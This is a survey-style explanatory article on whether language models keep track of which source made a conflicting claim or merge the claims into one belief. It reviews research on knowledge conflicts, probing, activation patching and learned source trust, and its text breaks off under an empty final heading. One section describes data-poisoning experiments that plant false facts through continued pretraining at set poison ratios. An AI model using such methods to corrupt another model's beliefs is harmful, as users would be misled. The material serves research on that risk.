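# Do language models keep track of who asserted what, or merge conflicting sources into one belief?

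## What would it mean for a model to keep track of who said what?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and the documents it learns from contradict each other. Suppose a developer trains a model on two biographies of the same woman that agree on everything except her birthplace, which one author gives as Tokyo and the other as Toronto. If a user asks where she was born, the model will give some answer, but it may or may not have retained which author made which claim. A source here is anyone or anything that asserts a claim, such as a person, a newspaper, the user, or a character in a novel.

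This matters because developers want models that tell the truth, and because researchers want to know what a model itself takes to be true. Both goals are harder to reach if a model is mostly a good imitation of many people who disagree.

Sources often disagree. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites an earlier finding that Google returns conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. The paper also describes contradictions that are only apparent. For example, two pages that disagree about George Washington's occupation can both be right, because one George Washington was the first US president and another, born in 1907, played jazz trombone.

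### From training text to an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. To answer a question, the model again predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

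Lincroft and colleagues point out that each time a model runs, it can draw only on its weights and the text in its prompt. Researchers call what the weights store parametric knowledge and the text in the prompt context, which includes any documents that a search tool has fetched. Unless someone pastes the biographies into the prompt, the model can't consult them. Whatever it retains about the author who gave Toronto is in its weights, in whatever form training left it.

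Contradictions can therefore occur in different places, and *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gave these the names that most later work uses. If the model learned Tokyo in training and the user pastes in the Toronto biography, that is a context-memory conflict. If the user pastes in both biographies, it is an inter-context conflict. The opening case, with both biographies in the training data and neither in the prompt, is an intra-memory conflict. Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts mainly to facts that changed after training and to misinformation. Intra-memory conflicts come largely from inconsistent training data, and they show up when a user rephrases a question and gets a different answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses this scheme.

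A model doesn't always have to choose between conflicting sources. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) splits inter-context conflict into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. If one document gives a novelist's birthplace as Japan and another as Tokyo, they plausibly differ only in granularity and are both correct. If two critics disagree about her novels, an accurate summary has to attribute each opinion to the critic who holds it.

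### Why a plain question is not enough

There are three things a model could do with Tokyo and Toronto.

Suppose one author writes that a person was born in Tokyo, and another writes that the same person was born in Toronto. A model that reads both could keep track of the sources, answering "Tokyo" when asked for the birthplace according to the first author and "Toronto" when asked according to the second. An answer is source-conditional if it changes correctly when the question names a different source.

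It could let one claim win. Tokyo displaces Toronto, and the model answers Tokyo whoever the question names.

A model could also pool the claims, keeping both in something like a tally that doesn't record who made each one. Its answer would then reflect all the sources together and stay the same whichever source the question names.

Some numbers help here. Suppose author A wrote 80% of the documents about this woman and always gives Tokyo, while author B wrote the other 20% and always gives Toronto. A model that tracks sources should follow a mixture formula:

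P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(answer | source)

The sum runs over all the sources. The first factor is the probability that a given source is speaking, given the prompt. The second is the probability that this source would give that answer to the question. The equation is a simplified version of one that Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Their equation has "latent concepts" instead of sources, and one of their examples is the usual layout of a Wikipedia biography. They assume a model that fits its training distribution exactly, which real models do only approximately.

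A plain question gives no hint about who is speaking, so the source-tracking model weights each author's answer by how much that author wrote. This gives Tokyo a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. A pooling model with an 80/20 tally also gives Tokyo a probability of 0.8, so sampling many answers to the question can't distinguish the two. If the experimenter records only the most probable answer, all three kinds of model answer Tokyo.

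Adding "according to B" to the prompt breaks the tie by raising P(B | prompt) to 1, so the source-tracking model answers Toronto.

| | Plain question, many samples | Plain question, most probable answer | "According to B", many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks sources | 80% Tokyo, 20% Toronto | Tokyo | Toronto |
| One claim wins | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Pools claims | 80% Tokyo, 20% Toronto | Tokyo | 80% Tokyo, 20% Toronto |

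The prompt's style can be evidence that B is speaking, even if the prompt doesn't name B. Suppose B opens 90% of documents with a quotation, A opens only 10% that way, and the prompt opens with a quotation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is speaking is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.69. A source-tracking model should therefore give Toronto a probability of about 69%.

Numbers can be averaged, unlike cities, so a model that merges conflicting numbers could either mix them or average them. Suppose A and B write equally often, and A credits the woman with 10 novels while B credits her with 20. A model that mixes the claims would answer 10 half the time and 20 half the time, giving a distribution with two peaks. A model that averages them would answer 15, a figure neither author gave. The mean over many samples is 15 in both cases, so an experimenter has to look at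 the whole distribution to tell them apart. Two peaks don't show that the model tracks sources, since a model that pools its sources can produce them too. To test for source tracking, the experimenter has to name a source and see whether one of the peaks disappears.

### What training rewards

Next-token training should favour tracking sources when a document contains enough clues to its author. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In the 80/20 case, with the birthplace treated as a single token, a model that tracks sources can predict the birthplace with no loss if the rest of the document identifies the author. A pooling model incurs an average loss of 0.72 bits. If nothing in the document points to the author, the lowest average loss any model can achieve is 0.72 bits, by predicting the 80/20 split.

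Picking a clear winner does badly on this measure. A model that put 99% on Tokyo and 1% on Toronto would have an average loss of about 1.34 bits, because it would give only 1% to the right answer on one document in five. True averaging does even worse on the novels, because "15" is never the next token.

So pretraining rewards a model for tracking sources when documents contain clues about who wrote them, and otherwise for matching how often each claim appears. This holds for an ideal predictor, but the effect may be weak in practice, since tracking the source improves prediction by less than a bit on one token in a document that may run to thousands. Real models also have limited capacity and learn shortcuts, so experiments are needed to find out what they learn from contradictory documents.

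### Language models as models of agents

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the best-known argument that models infer who is speaking. It proposes that a model predicting text sometimes infers approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who wrote the text. These representations would then drive what the model writes next.

Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. Authors of type A believe one set of propositions, authors of type B believe a different set, and authors of type O believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article has one author and contains ten propositions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without author labels and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than today's transformers) to predict them.

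When the trained network generated articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. If the two sets were equally large and had nothing in common, a network that drew every proposition from one pool would write an article that stayed within a single set only about once in 500 attempts, so the trained network was clearly keeping authors apart. A simple classifier could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type.

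Andreas concluded that if the writers of a corpus hold incompatible views, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe any particular proposition. In his view, only the individual agents that the model imitates in a given context have beliefs. He was partly answering *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), which ascribed beliefs to whole models. That paper tested whether models' answers stayed the same under paraphrase and whether they were logically consistent. For example, a model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain. Models of around 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored under 70% for consistency on the paraphrase test.

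We can use the word "belief" without settling that dispute. In an operational sense, a model believes a claim if it answers and reasons from it, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. Each of these properties comes in degrees, and a model can have some without the others. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes a similar point about internal representations. It argues that coherence alone is too weak a test, because many structures inside a model will be roughly coherent, and that accuracy, uniformity across subjects and actual use must also count. A model can track sources and still have a belief of its own. It could answer Tokyo when asked what A said, Toronto when asked what B said, and still favour Tokyo when no source is named, much as a historian would.

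It is unclear how far the toy result carries over, because the encyclopedia is about as easy as the problem gets, with three kinds of author, one per article, and a clue in nearly every sentence. Andreas also cites a more natural case, a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit's value controlled the sentiment of the text it generated. But a reviewer's attitude to a product is only a small part of who the reviewer is, and Andreas describes such results as narrow slices of an agent's state.

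Theory gives some support for source inference but does not settle whether models do it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states and found that the activations encoded a probability distribution over those states. The factor P(source | prompt) would require such a distribution if the hidden state were the author. But *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some data, a next-token predictor can exist whose final internal state does not adequately encode one. Next-token prediction therefore does not guarantee source inference, though the proof does not show that real models fail at it.

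Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop Andreas's idea and propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas (characters or types of speaker). Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, then refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, a plain question to a chatbot puts most of P(source | prompt) on the Assistant rather than on either biographer. The formula then doesn't explain what determines where the Assistant thinks the woman was born.

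### What counts as evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is whether a model's answer changes when the experimenter changes only the named source. But a model could pass this test by memorising that "Toronto" tends to follow B's name, without connecting the claim to anything else. A better test is to ask for a consequence that B never wrote down, such as the continent on which, according to B, she was born.

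Researchers can also study a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from those activations, such as the author of a passage or the truth of a statement. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains why a high score needs a comparison. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples, so researchers also train it on random labels and check how much worse it does. The larger difficulty is that a probe can find information that the model never uses. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with no bearing on the model's task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care over what to conclude from the mere presence of information in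 a network. If the prompt contains B's name, a probe that reads "B" from the activations may only be detecting the name, so the more informative probes recover a source that the text leaves unstated, as Andreas's did. With probes for truth, it is also unclear whose view of the truth they detect.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the model's activations. In activation patching, they save an activation from a run on one prompt, then use it to replace the matching activation in a run on a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If patching an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run shifts the output towards Paris, that activation carried something that matters to the answer.

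For the biographies, the obvious experiment is to save an activation from a question about what A claims and insert it into a question about what B claims. If the answer changes from Toronto to Tokyo, the activation may have carried either "the source is A" or just "Tokyo". To tell which, the experimenter can instead take the activation from a question about what A claims about a different person, whom A places in Lima. The answer about the woman will then become Tokyo if the activation carries the source, or Lima if it carries the answer.

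Heimersheim and Nanda caution that restoring a behaviour shows that an activation was sufficient for it, while breaking the behaviour shows that the activation was necessary, and neither implies the other. For example, when two components do the same job, knocking out one may change little. The results also hold only for the kinds of prompt the experimenter tried.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) ran a real version of the opening case, with 1,000 invented people who each had two biographies that differed in one fact, either a university or an employer. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, predictions grew steadily more confident until about layer 40 and then became uncertain, while those of a model trained on one biography per person stayed confident. This suggests that the rival fact survived training. The researchers could often flip the answer by patching in saved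 activations, either from prompts about other people with the same university or employer, or from the model trained on one biography per person. Both kinds of patch favoured one fact over its rival, with no author attached to either fact. The biographies listed birth dates, degrees and jobs, and the two versions had no named authors whom a question could mention, so the experiment did not test whether the model tracks sources.

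## What does a model believe after training on documents that contradict each other?

The simplest thing a model could do with contradictory documents is match how often each claim appears. As the 80/20 example showed, plain questions can't distinguish such a model from one that tracks sources. But they can show whether anything besides frequency affects which claim the model favors, such as whether the claim is true or how well the false claims fit together.

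### How often a claim appears

The GPT-Neo and GPT-J models were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text, so researchers can compare what the models recall with their training data. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, took facts from a standard test set and counted how many documents in the Pile mention both the subject and the answer. The rarer the pairing, the worse the models did. A crude baseline got about 60% of the facts right by picking whichever candidate of the right type shared the most documents with the subject. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, did no better when it chose from the same candidates.

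In 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers, the word it gave appears with the subject in more documents than the right answer does. For example, it gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, whose name appears with London in 246 documents and with Detroit, the right answer, in 19. For the rarest pairings of subject and right answer, the figure was 95%, partly because almost any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often if the right answer hardly ever does.

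The number of documents that mention two names together also differs from the number that assert a link between them. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia, its owner, in 1,744. GPT-J named Google as the owner, though presumably few of the documents mentioning Google made that claim. If so, documents can push a model toward a claim they never make.

These models are old, but frequency still matters. *Memory vs. Context?* covers 31 models and finds that they tend to stick to memorised answers more when the topic is frequent, though the effect's size varies a lot between model families.

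### Outnumbering a fact the model already knows

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) changed the frequencies that Kang and Choi could only observe. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on documents about 52 well-established facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal and that Paris is the capital of France. Each fact had one false alternative, such as the tiger or Marseille. The documents imitated news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other styles. The researchers varied the poison ratio, the share of documents that gave the false answer.

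| Poison ratio | Answers that matched the false claim, all model sizes | Average lead of the true answer at the last layer, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

The last column is in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. On a single fact, a lead of −7.3 would make the false answer's first token about 1,500 times as probable as the true one's. (In their abstract, Churina and colleagues give "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but their detailed results support that figure only from 90% up.)

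The models didn't become much more hesitant as the ratio rose. False answers replaced true ones, while the share of answers that matched neither claim mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. This looks more like one claim displacing the other than like the models learning that people disagree.

Recent, concentrated repetition seems to affect a model's answers much more per document than earlier pretraining does. Under full poisoning, preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps, although the models must have read that Paris is the capital of France far more often than that during pretraining. Simply counting how often a model has read each claim can't explain this shift. With evenly split documents, the false answer came out only about a third of the time, which makes sense if pretraining still favoured the true answer.

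Churina and colleagues looked for where in the network the false answer takes over, using the logit lens, which turns the activations at an intermediate layer into a next-token prediction, skipping the remaining layers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answers gained their lead in layers 25 to 36. On the cheetah question, "cheetah" scored higher than "tiger" for about the first 26 layers of a heavily poisoned model. "Tiger" took the lead at around layer 28, and the model ended with a difference of −11.5.

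There is only weak evidence that the poisoned model retains the right answer and overrides it just before output. Averaged over all 52 facts, the middle layers favoured neither answer by much, and individual facts varied widely, so the cheetah example is not typical. The researchers could restore the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases by patching in activations from a clean checkpoint, but those activations may themselves have supplied the right answer. The result shows that the poisoned model's later layers could still produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model had retained it.

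The models believed the false claims to some extent, if believing a claim means reasoning from it as well as repeating it. The researchers asked models to explain their answers at different points in the poisoned training. Early on, one said that helium has atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. But the prompt included the false answer, so a model that merely went along with its prompt might have given the same explanation. With further training, the false answers persisted while the explanations broke down into repeated phrases. Questions in Russian also suggest something shallower than a full change of belief. The models lost correct answers there too, but gave more answers that matched neither claim. A belief independent of wording should have carried over better to Russian.

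### Errors that agree with each other

*Layer of Truth* paired each fact with a single false alternative, so all the misinformation about that fact was consistent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared consistent errors with inconsistent ones to test whether training favours the correct answer when true and false answers are equally common.

Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random, so a wrong solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, the errors were coherent, meaning that all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. The random version is like training on a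 competent author and a careless one, while the coherent version replaces the careless author with a careful one who has learned the wrong algebra.

Such a model can assign the correct solution a higher probability than a particular wrong one just because it can't predict which error will appear. A pairwise test, which compares those two probabilities, can therefore be misleading. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and, because it hasn't memorised which error was in its training data, divides the other 0.5 equally among ten possible errors. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any single error, so the model passes the pairwise test on every problem even though it has only matched the frequencies in its data.

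Krestnikov's revised paper therefore uses an aggregate share, which counts every error that the program generating the data could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matches those frequencies scores exactly 0.500, however many forms the error can take. A score reliably above 0.500 shows a real preference for the correct answer.

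| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | Random errors: aggregate share | Coherent errors: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favoured the truth over random errors, but only by 9 points. The share was almost the same at that size on a second set of problems, 59.4%. The advantage was 37 points on the pairwise test.

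Small models assign some probability to strings that weren't in their training data, so the low shares of the smaller models don't mean that they favored false answers. In a related test on data with no errors, a model of 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability, where a perfect model would have given it 100%.

Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over coherent errors. The correct solutions' shares were slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. On problems where the two solutions had equal length, the shares ran from 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov found the same lack of preference in models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had consistent substitutions, such as Japan for every mention of France. In one unexplained exception, the correct answer's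 share was 55.6% for the 86-million-parameter model when a consistent false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in a derivation and left the later steps correct.

When the errors are coherent, a model tends to favor the answer that is more frequent in its training data. In a model of 3.5 million parameters, the false answer was more probable than the correct one on 72% of problems when false solutions made up 60% of the data, and on 90% when they made up 80%. Random errors have less effect than their frequency would predict. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct answer 20%, but a model of 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%.

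Random errors also do less damage than coherent errors to the answers a model writes. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve problems, the one trained on random errors got 52.8% right, and the one trained on coherent errors got 35.5%. Some of this gap can be explained without a preference for truth, because when the probability of a wrong answer is split among many strings, the correct answer can become the most likely one without gaining any probability. Mistakes that many sources make in the same way are the greater concern for truthfulness.

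### A withdrawn explanation

Krestnikov originally explained models' preference for truth as a result of compression. On this account, a model has limited capacity, so training should favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description. Correct mathematics follows from a few rules, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. But a coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so training should favour neither.

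Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference depends on description length, and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the work. Two experiments had seemed to support the claim. In the first, the wrong solutions followed two false rules instead of one, chosen at random for each problem. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79% because the model split its probability between two errors, but the aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second experiment used one false rule that depended on a table of constants, and lengthened the table from 1 entry to 64. A longer table takes longer to describe, so if the claim were right, the share of the correct answer should have risen. At 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

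A further experiment suggests that how strongly a model favors the correct answer depends on whether it can predict the error. Krestnikov scored every model against the same list of possible errors for each problem and changed only how the training data picked an error from the list. When the pick was random, models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct answer a share of between 54.5% and 56.8%. When a digit in the problem determined the error, so that a model could learn to predict it, that share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%.

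In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer was still almost twice as probable as the error that the digit picked out, so this result doesn't show that the false answer became more probable than the correct one. The share fell below 50% because other errors on the list also received some probability. Krestnikov can't tell whether the model moved towards the false system or its arithmetic just became less certain.

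### Contradictions from real text

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) wanted contradictions of the kind that models meet in ordinary text, so they built a dataset, *DYNAMICQA*, from the edit histories of Wikipedia and of Wikidata, a public database of facts. They treated a fact as static if Wikidata recorded no edits to it, and as temporal if there was more than one. To find disputable facts, they searched Wikipedia's controversial articles for places where one editor had replaced a word and the next had changed it back. The dataset has about 2,500 questions each on static and temporal facts, and 694 on disputable ones.

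They expected models to be less certain about facts that change (temporal facts) or attract disputes (disputable facts) than about static ones. To measure this, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated the semantic entropy, which is how widely the model spread its probability over the groups. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters. Two had higher entropy on temporal facts than on static ones, and two had higher entropy on disputable facts than on static ones, but only Mistral showed both differences.

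A clearer difference appeared when the researchers added a passage to the prompt with an answer the model hadn't given on its own. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer for 78% of static facts, 61% of temporal facts and 64% of disputable ones. The other two models also switched most often on static facts. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that for temporal and disputable facts, the passage has to overcome several competing answers at once, though one might expect a model that has read conflicting claims to be easier to sway. The number of past edits was among the best predictors of whether a model would switch, but all their predictors together explained only 14% of the variation.

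This may not reflect conflict inside the model. Without a passage, the three models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly. Many of the questions concern obscure subjects, so scattered answers may come from a model not having learned the facts. Sampling can't easily distinguish a model that has learned two answers from one that has learned none, and semantic entropy had practically no correlation with how far a passage moved Llama-2's answers on temporal facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper that revisits DynamicQA, still calls for new measures of such conflict. Edits over time are also an imperfect stand-in for disagreement. Two documents that name different prime ministers may both have been right when written, and a model needs their dates more than their authors to reconcile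 them.

### Two facts competing inside one model

Looking inside the model avoids part of this problem, because an experimenter who has planted both facts knows what the model has read. Pham and colleagues did this using their 1,000 invented people with conflicting biographies. They also included 1,000 people with one biography each, and trained a comparison model on the same data minus the second biography in each conflicting pair. They replaced the names of universities and companies with random words so that pretraining could not favour either answer.

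They then asked each model to complete sentences such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", and used the logit lens to follow the prediction from layer to layer. In all four models they tested, including GPT-2 XL, the conflict showed up only near the end of the network, as the rival answer gained probability.

*Layer of Truth* also found its effect in the last layers, using different facts and models. However, both studies used the logit lens, which Pham and colleagues note is less reliable in earlier layers. A conflict might exist in those layers in a form that the lens can't detect.

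The researchers then used patching to try to flip the model's answer from the fact in the second biography to the fact in the first. They replaced activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Activations from a prompt about another person with the right university could also carry information about that person. Patching from the comparison model avoids this because that model was trained on only the first biography and can process exactly the same prompt.

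They tried replacing the output of a whole attention layer, and replacing selected attention heads, the components within a layer that move information from one token's position to another's. For the second method, they chose the 30 heads that contributed most to the unwanted answer. They then repeated both methods on DynamicQA. The table shows how often patching from the comparison model flipped the answer.

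| Model | Best layer, invented people | Best layer, DynamicQA | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

Patching worked much less well on DynamicQA in every model. One likely reason is that the two answers are less cleanly separated there. After the researchers excluded heads that raised the probability of both answers, OPT-2.7B had about 14 heads left per conflict for the invented people, but only 7 for DynamicQA. The real subjects had already appeared in the models' pretraining data, an unknown number of times and in unknown contexts. Even these conflicts were partly artificial, since the researchers created them by substituting a false answer into a real passage and training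 on both versions. When a contradiction comes entirely from a model's original training data, the answers may be even harder to separate.

Pham and colleagues also looked for a general mechanism for settling conflicts. They patched only the attention heads that mattered in at least half of all the conflicts. This flipped between 5% and 52% of answers about the invented people, depending on the model, and between 3% and 29% on DynamicQA. They tentatively concluded that there is probably no such mechanism. In their view, separate circuits retrieve the two facts, and the model gives whichever answer the prompt activates more strongly. Their search was coarse and left out the other main component of each layer, the MLP, which earlier research had linked to factual recall.

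### Is that separation?

If this account is right, the model has kept the two universities as separate facts. But a model can store two claims separately without storing who made either of them, just as a person can remember hearing two different dates for a party and forget who gave which. When asked a plain question, such a model answers with the stronger claim. If naming an author doesn't change that answer, the answer is pooled in the sense that matters here, even if the two facts are stored in different attention heads.

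Each of the two facts would need a link to a cue that identifies its source. Models can learn to retrieve a fact only in response to a particular cue. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained a model on pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless marker. The model then gave the second name a high probability if the prompt contained the first name and the marker, but almost none if it contained the first name alone. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues taught a model that certain people were other people's mothers, then trained it on half the pairs to say that the mother was abusing the child. The model extended the accusation to the other half, and still answered the original question about mothers correctly. So two readings of the same memory can coexist, and the wording of the question determines which one the model uses. But the marker stood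 for a relation between two people, and to track sources it would have to stand for whoever made the claim. The two readings also don't contradict each other, since a mother can be abusive.

The digit in Krestnikov's experiment was almost a source cue. It indicated which error the unreliable author would make on a given problem, but not whether that author was writing. To predict the next solution, the model still had to divide its probability between the correct answer and the error.

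The other training sets had no such cue either. The invented people's biographies had no named authors, and in *Layer of Truth* the true and false claims both appeared in a mixture of styles. (If one claim had appeared only in encyclopedia entries and the other only in forum posts, a model might have learned to favour one style.) Training therefore did not encourage the models to keep track of sources, because doing so would not have improved their predictions. Pham and colleagues' design could be changed to add a cue by attributing each person's first biography to one author and the second to another, then asking the model where each author says the person studied. If naming an author strengthened the heads that retrieve that author's version, the model would have linked each fact to its source. If the answer stayed the same whichever author was named, the model would have stored both facts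 without recording who claimed which.

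## Does training teach a model which sources to trust?

When training documents name their sources, a model can learn which sources usually agree with the rest of its training data, and then learn more from those sources than from others. In that limited sense, training would have taught the model to trust some sources over others, whether or not it could later report what each had claimed.

### Two meaningless tags

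*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with sources that mean nothing outside the experiment. Each source is a tag, a random six-character string placed before a definition. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that, according to the source "qwerty", the alias "xyz" stands for Cleopatra.

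In the first stage of training, the model reads definitions of aliases, each with one of two tags, and separate documents with questions and answers about those aliases. The answers fit the definitions that have the reliable tag. For example, the model reads that xyz is Cleopatra and, elsewhere, that xyz was a queen. The answers never fit the definitions that have the unreliable tag, so the model might read that abc is Socrates and, elsewhere, that abc lived in the UK. Only the definitions with the reliable tag therefore help the model predict the answers.

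In the second stage, the model reads definitions of new aliases for new people, with the same two tags but without questions and answers. The researchers then ask about the new aliases. A model has internalised a claim if it answers related questions as if the claim were true. For example, a model that has internalised "qwe is Marie Curie" will answer "scientist" when asked what qwe did. The model internalised the new definitions more when they had the reliable tag.

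Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model's training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produced it.

The main experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, on topics such as occupation and nationality. Each tag introduced 1,000 people in the first stage and 320 in the second. The researchers ran everything with 20 random seeds, drawing new tags and aliases each time, so the result can't be due to particular tags or aliases.

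The effect is small but statistically significant. The gap between the tags was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model answered those questions less accurately overall. Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. One likely reason is that a model can't detect that the unreliable tag is wrong unless it has already learned that Socrates didn't live in the UK. But the effect doesn't require pretraining on language. A tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak effect, and an image classifier showed a strong one when trained on enough definitions.

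The researchers also tried tags that were only partly reliable. When the tags carried no information about accuracy, the model internalised definitions more if they fitted the answers in its training data. When the tags correctly indicated accuracy in 95% of cases, the model internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. A model that has learned to trust a source can apparently also learn the source's mistakes, even when other training documents contradict them.

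### Word order and an unfamiliar tag

The effect depends on word order. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the effect appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition. Models did very badly whenever the alias came after the name, which fits the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". When the alias came first, then the name and then the tag, the effect disappeared on direct questions and was weaker on the others. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so a tag that comes after the name can't affect how the model predicts the name. For the same reason, a byline at the top of an article may teach a model more than one at the bottom.

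Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some of the definitions in the second stage a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the names behind these aliases, the model did better than it did with the reliable tag, a result the researchers couldn't explain. On this test, training seems to have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag without giving the reliable tag any advantage over an unfamiliar one. But when the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

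### How a tag could change what a model learns

One possible explanation involves gradients. A gradient shows how to change the weights so that the loss on a document changes fastest, and each training step moves the weights against it. If the model takes a small step of size η to learn a definition, its loss on a related question changes by approximately

−η × (gradient for the definition · gradient for the question)

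When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also lowers the loss on the question. The first stage may have aligned the gradients more for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag.

To check this, the researchers took a model trained only on first-stage data and measured the angle between the gradients for second-stage definitions and the gradients for their questions. The gradients were better aligned for the reliable tag, but it isn't clear why. Earlier theory suggests that training on small batches of documents favours aligned gradients. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it almost vanished when each step used the whole dataset. But large batches also made the model worse at everything else, so this is weak evidence for that explanation.

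Another possible explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions differently depending on their tags, and learn in the first stage to retrieve the ones with the reliable tag. New definitions with that tag would then be stored where the model already retrieves from. To test whether the model infers an alias's tag when it answers a question, the researchers trained a linear probe on its activations to recover the tag that had introduced the alias. With the standard word order, the probe could not recover the tag or even detect whether the alias had ever been defined. It did recover the tag when the alias came before the tag in the definition.

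The failure matters for source tracking, because the reliable tag had its effect in the standard order too. It suggests that a model can learn more from a trusted source without keeping a usable record of which claims came from that source. (A linear probe might miss a record in a more complicated form.)

One could also say that the model learned that one tag means "this is true" and the other means "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this description helpful, but doubt that anyone could have predicted the result from it, since nothing in training required the model to apply those meanings to new definitions. When they replaced the tags with the words "is" and "is not", the model internalised the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements on direct questions about names, but not on questions about attributes such as a person's country.

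### Two news outlets that disagree

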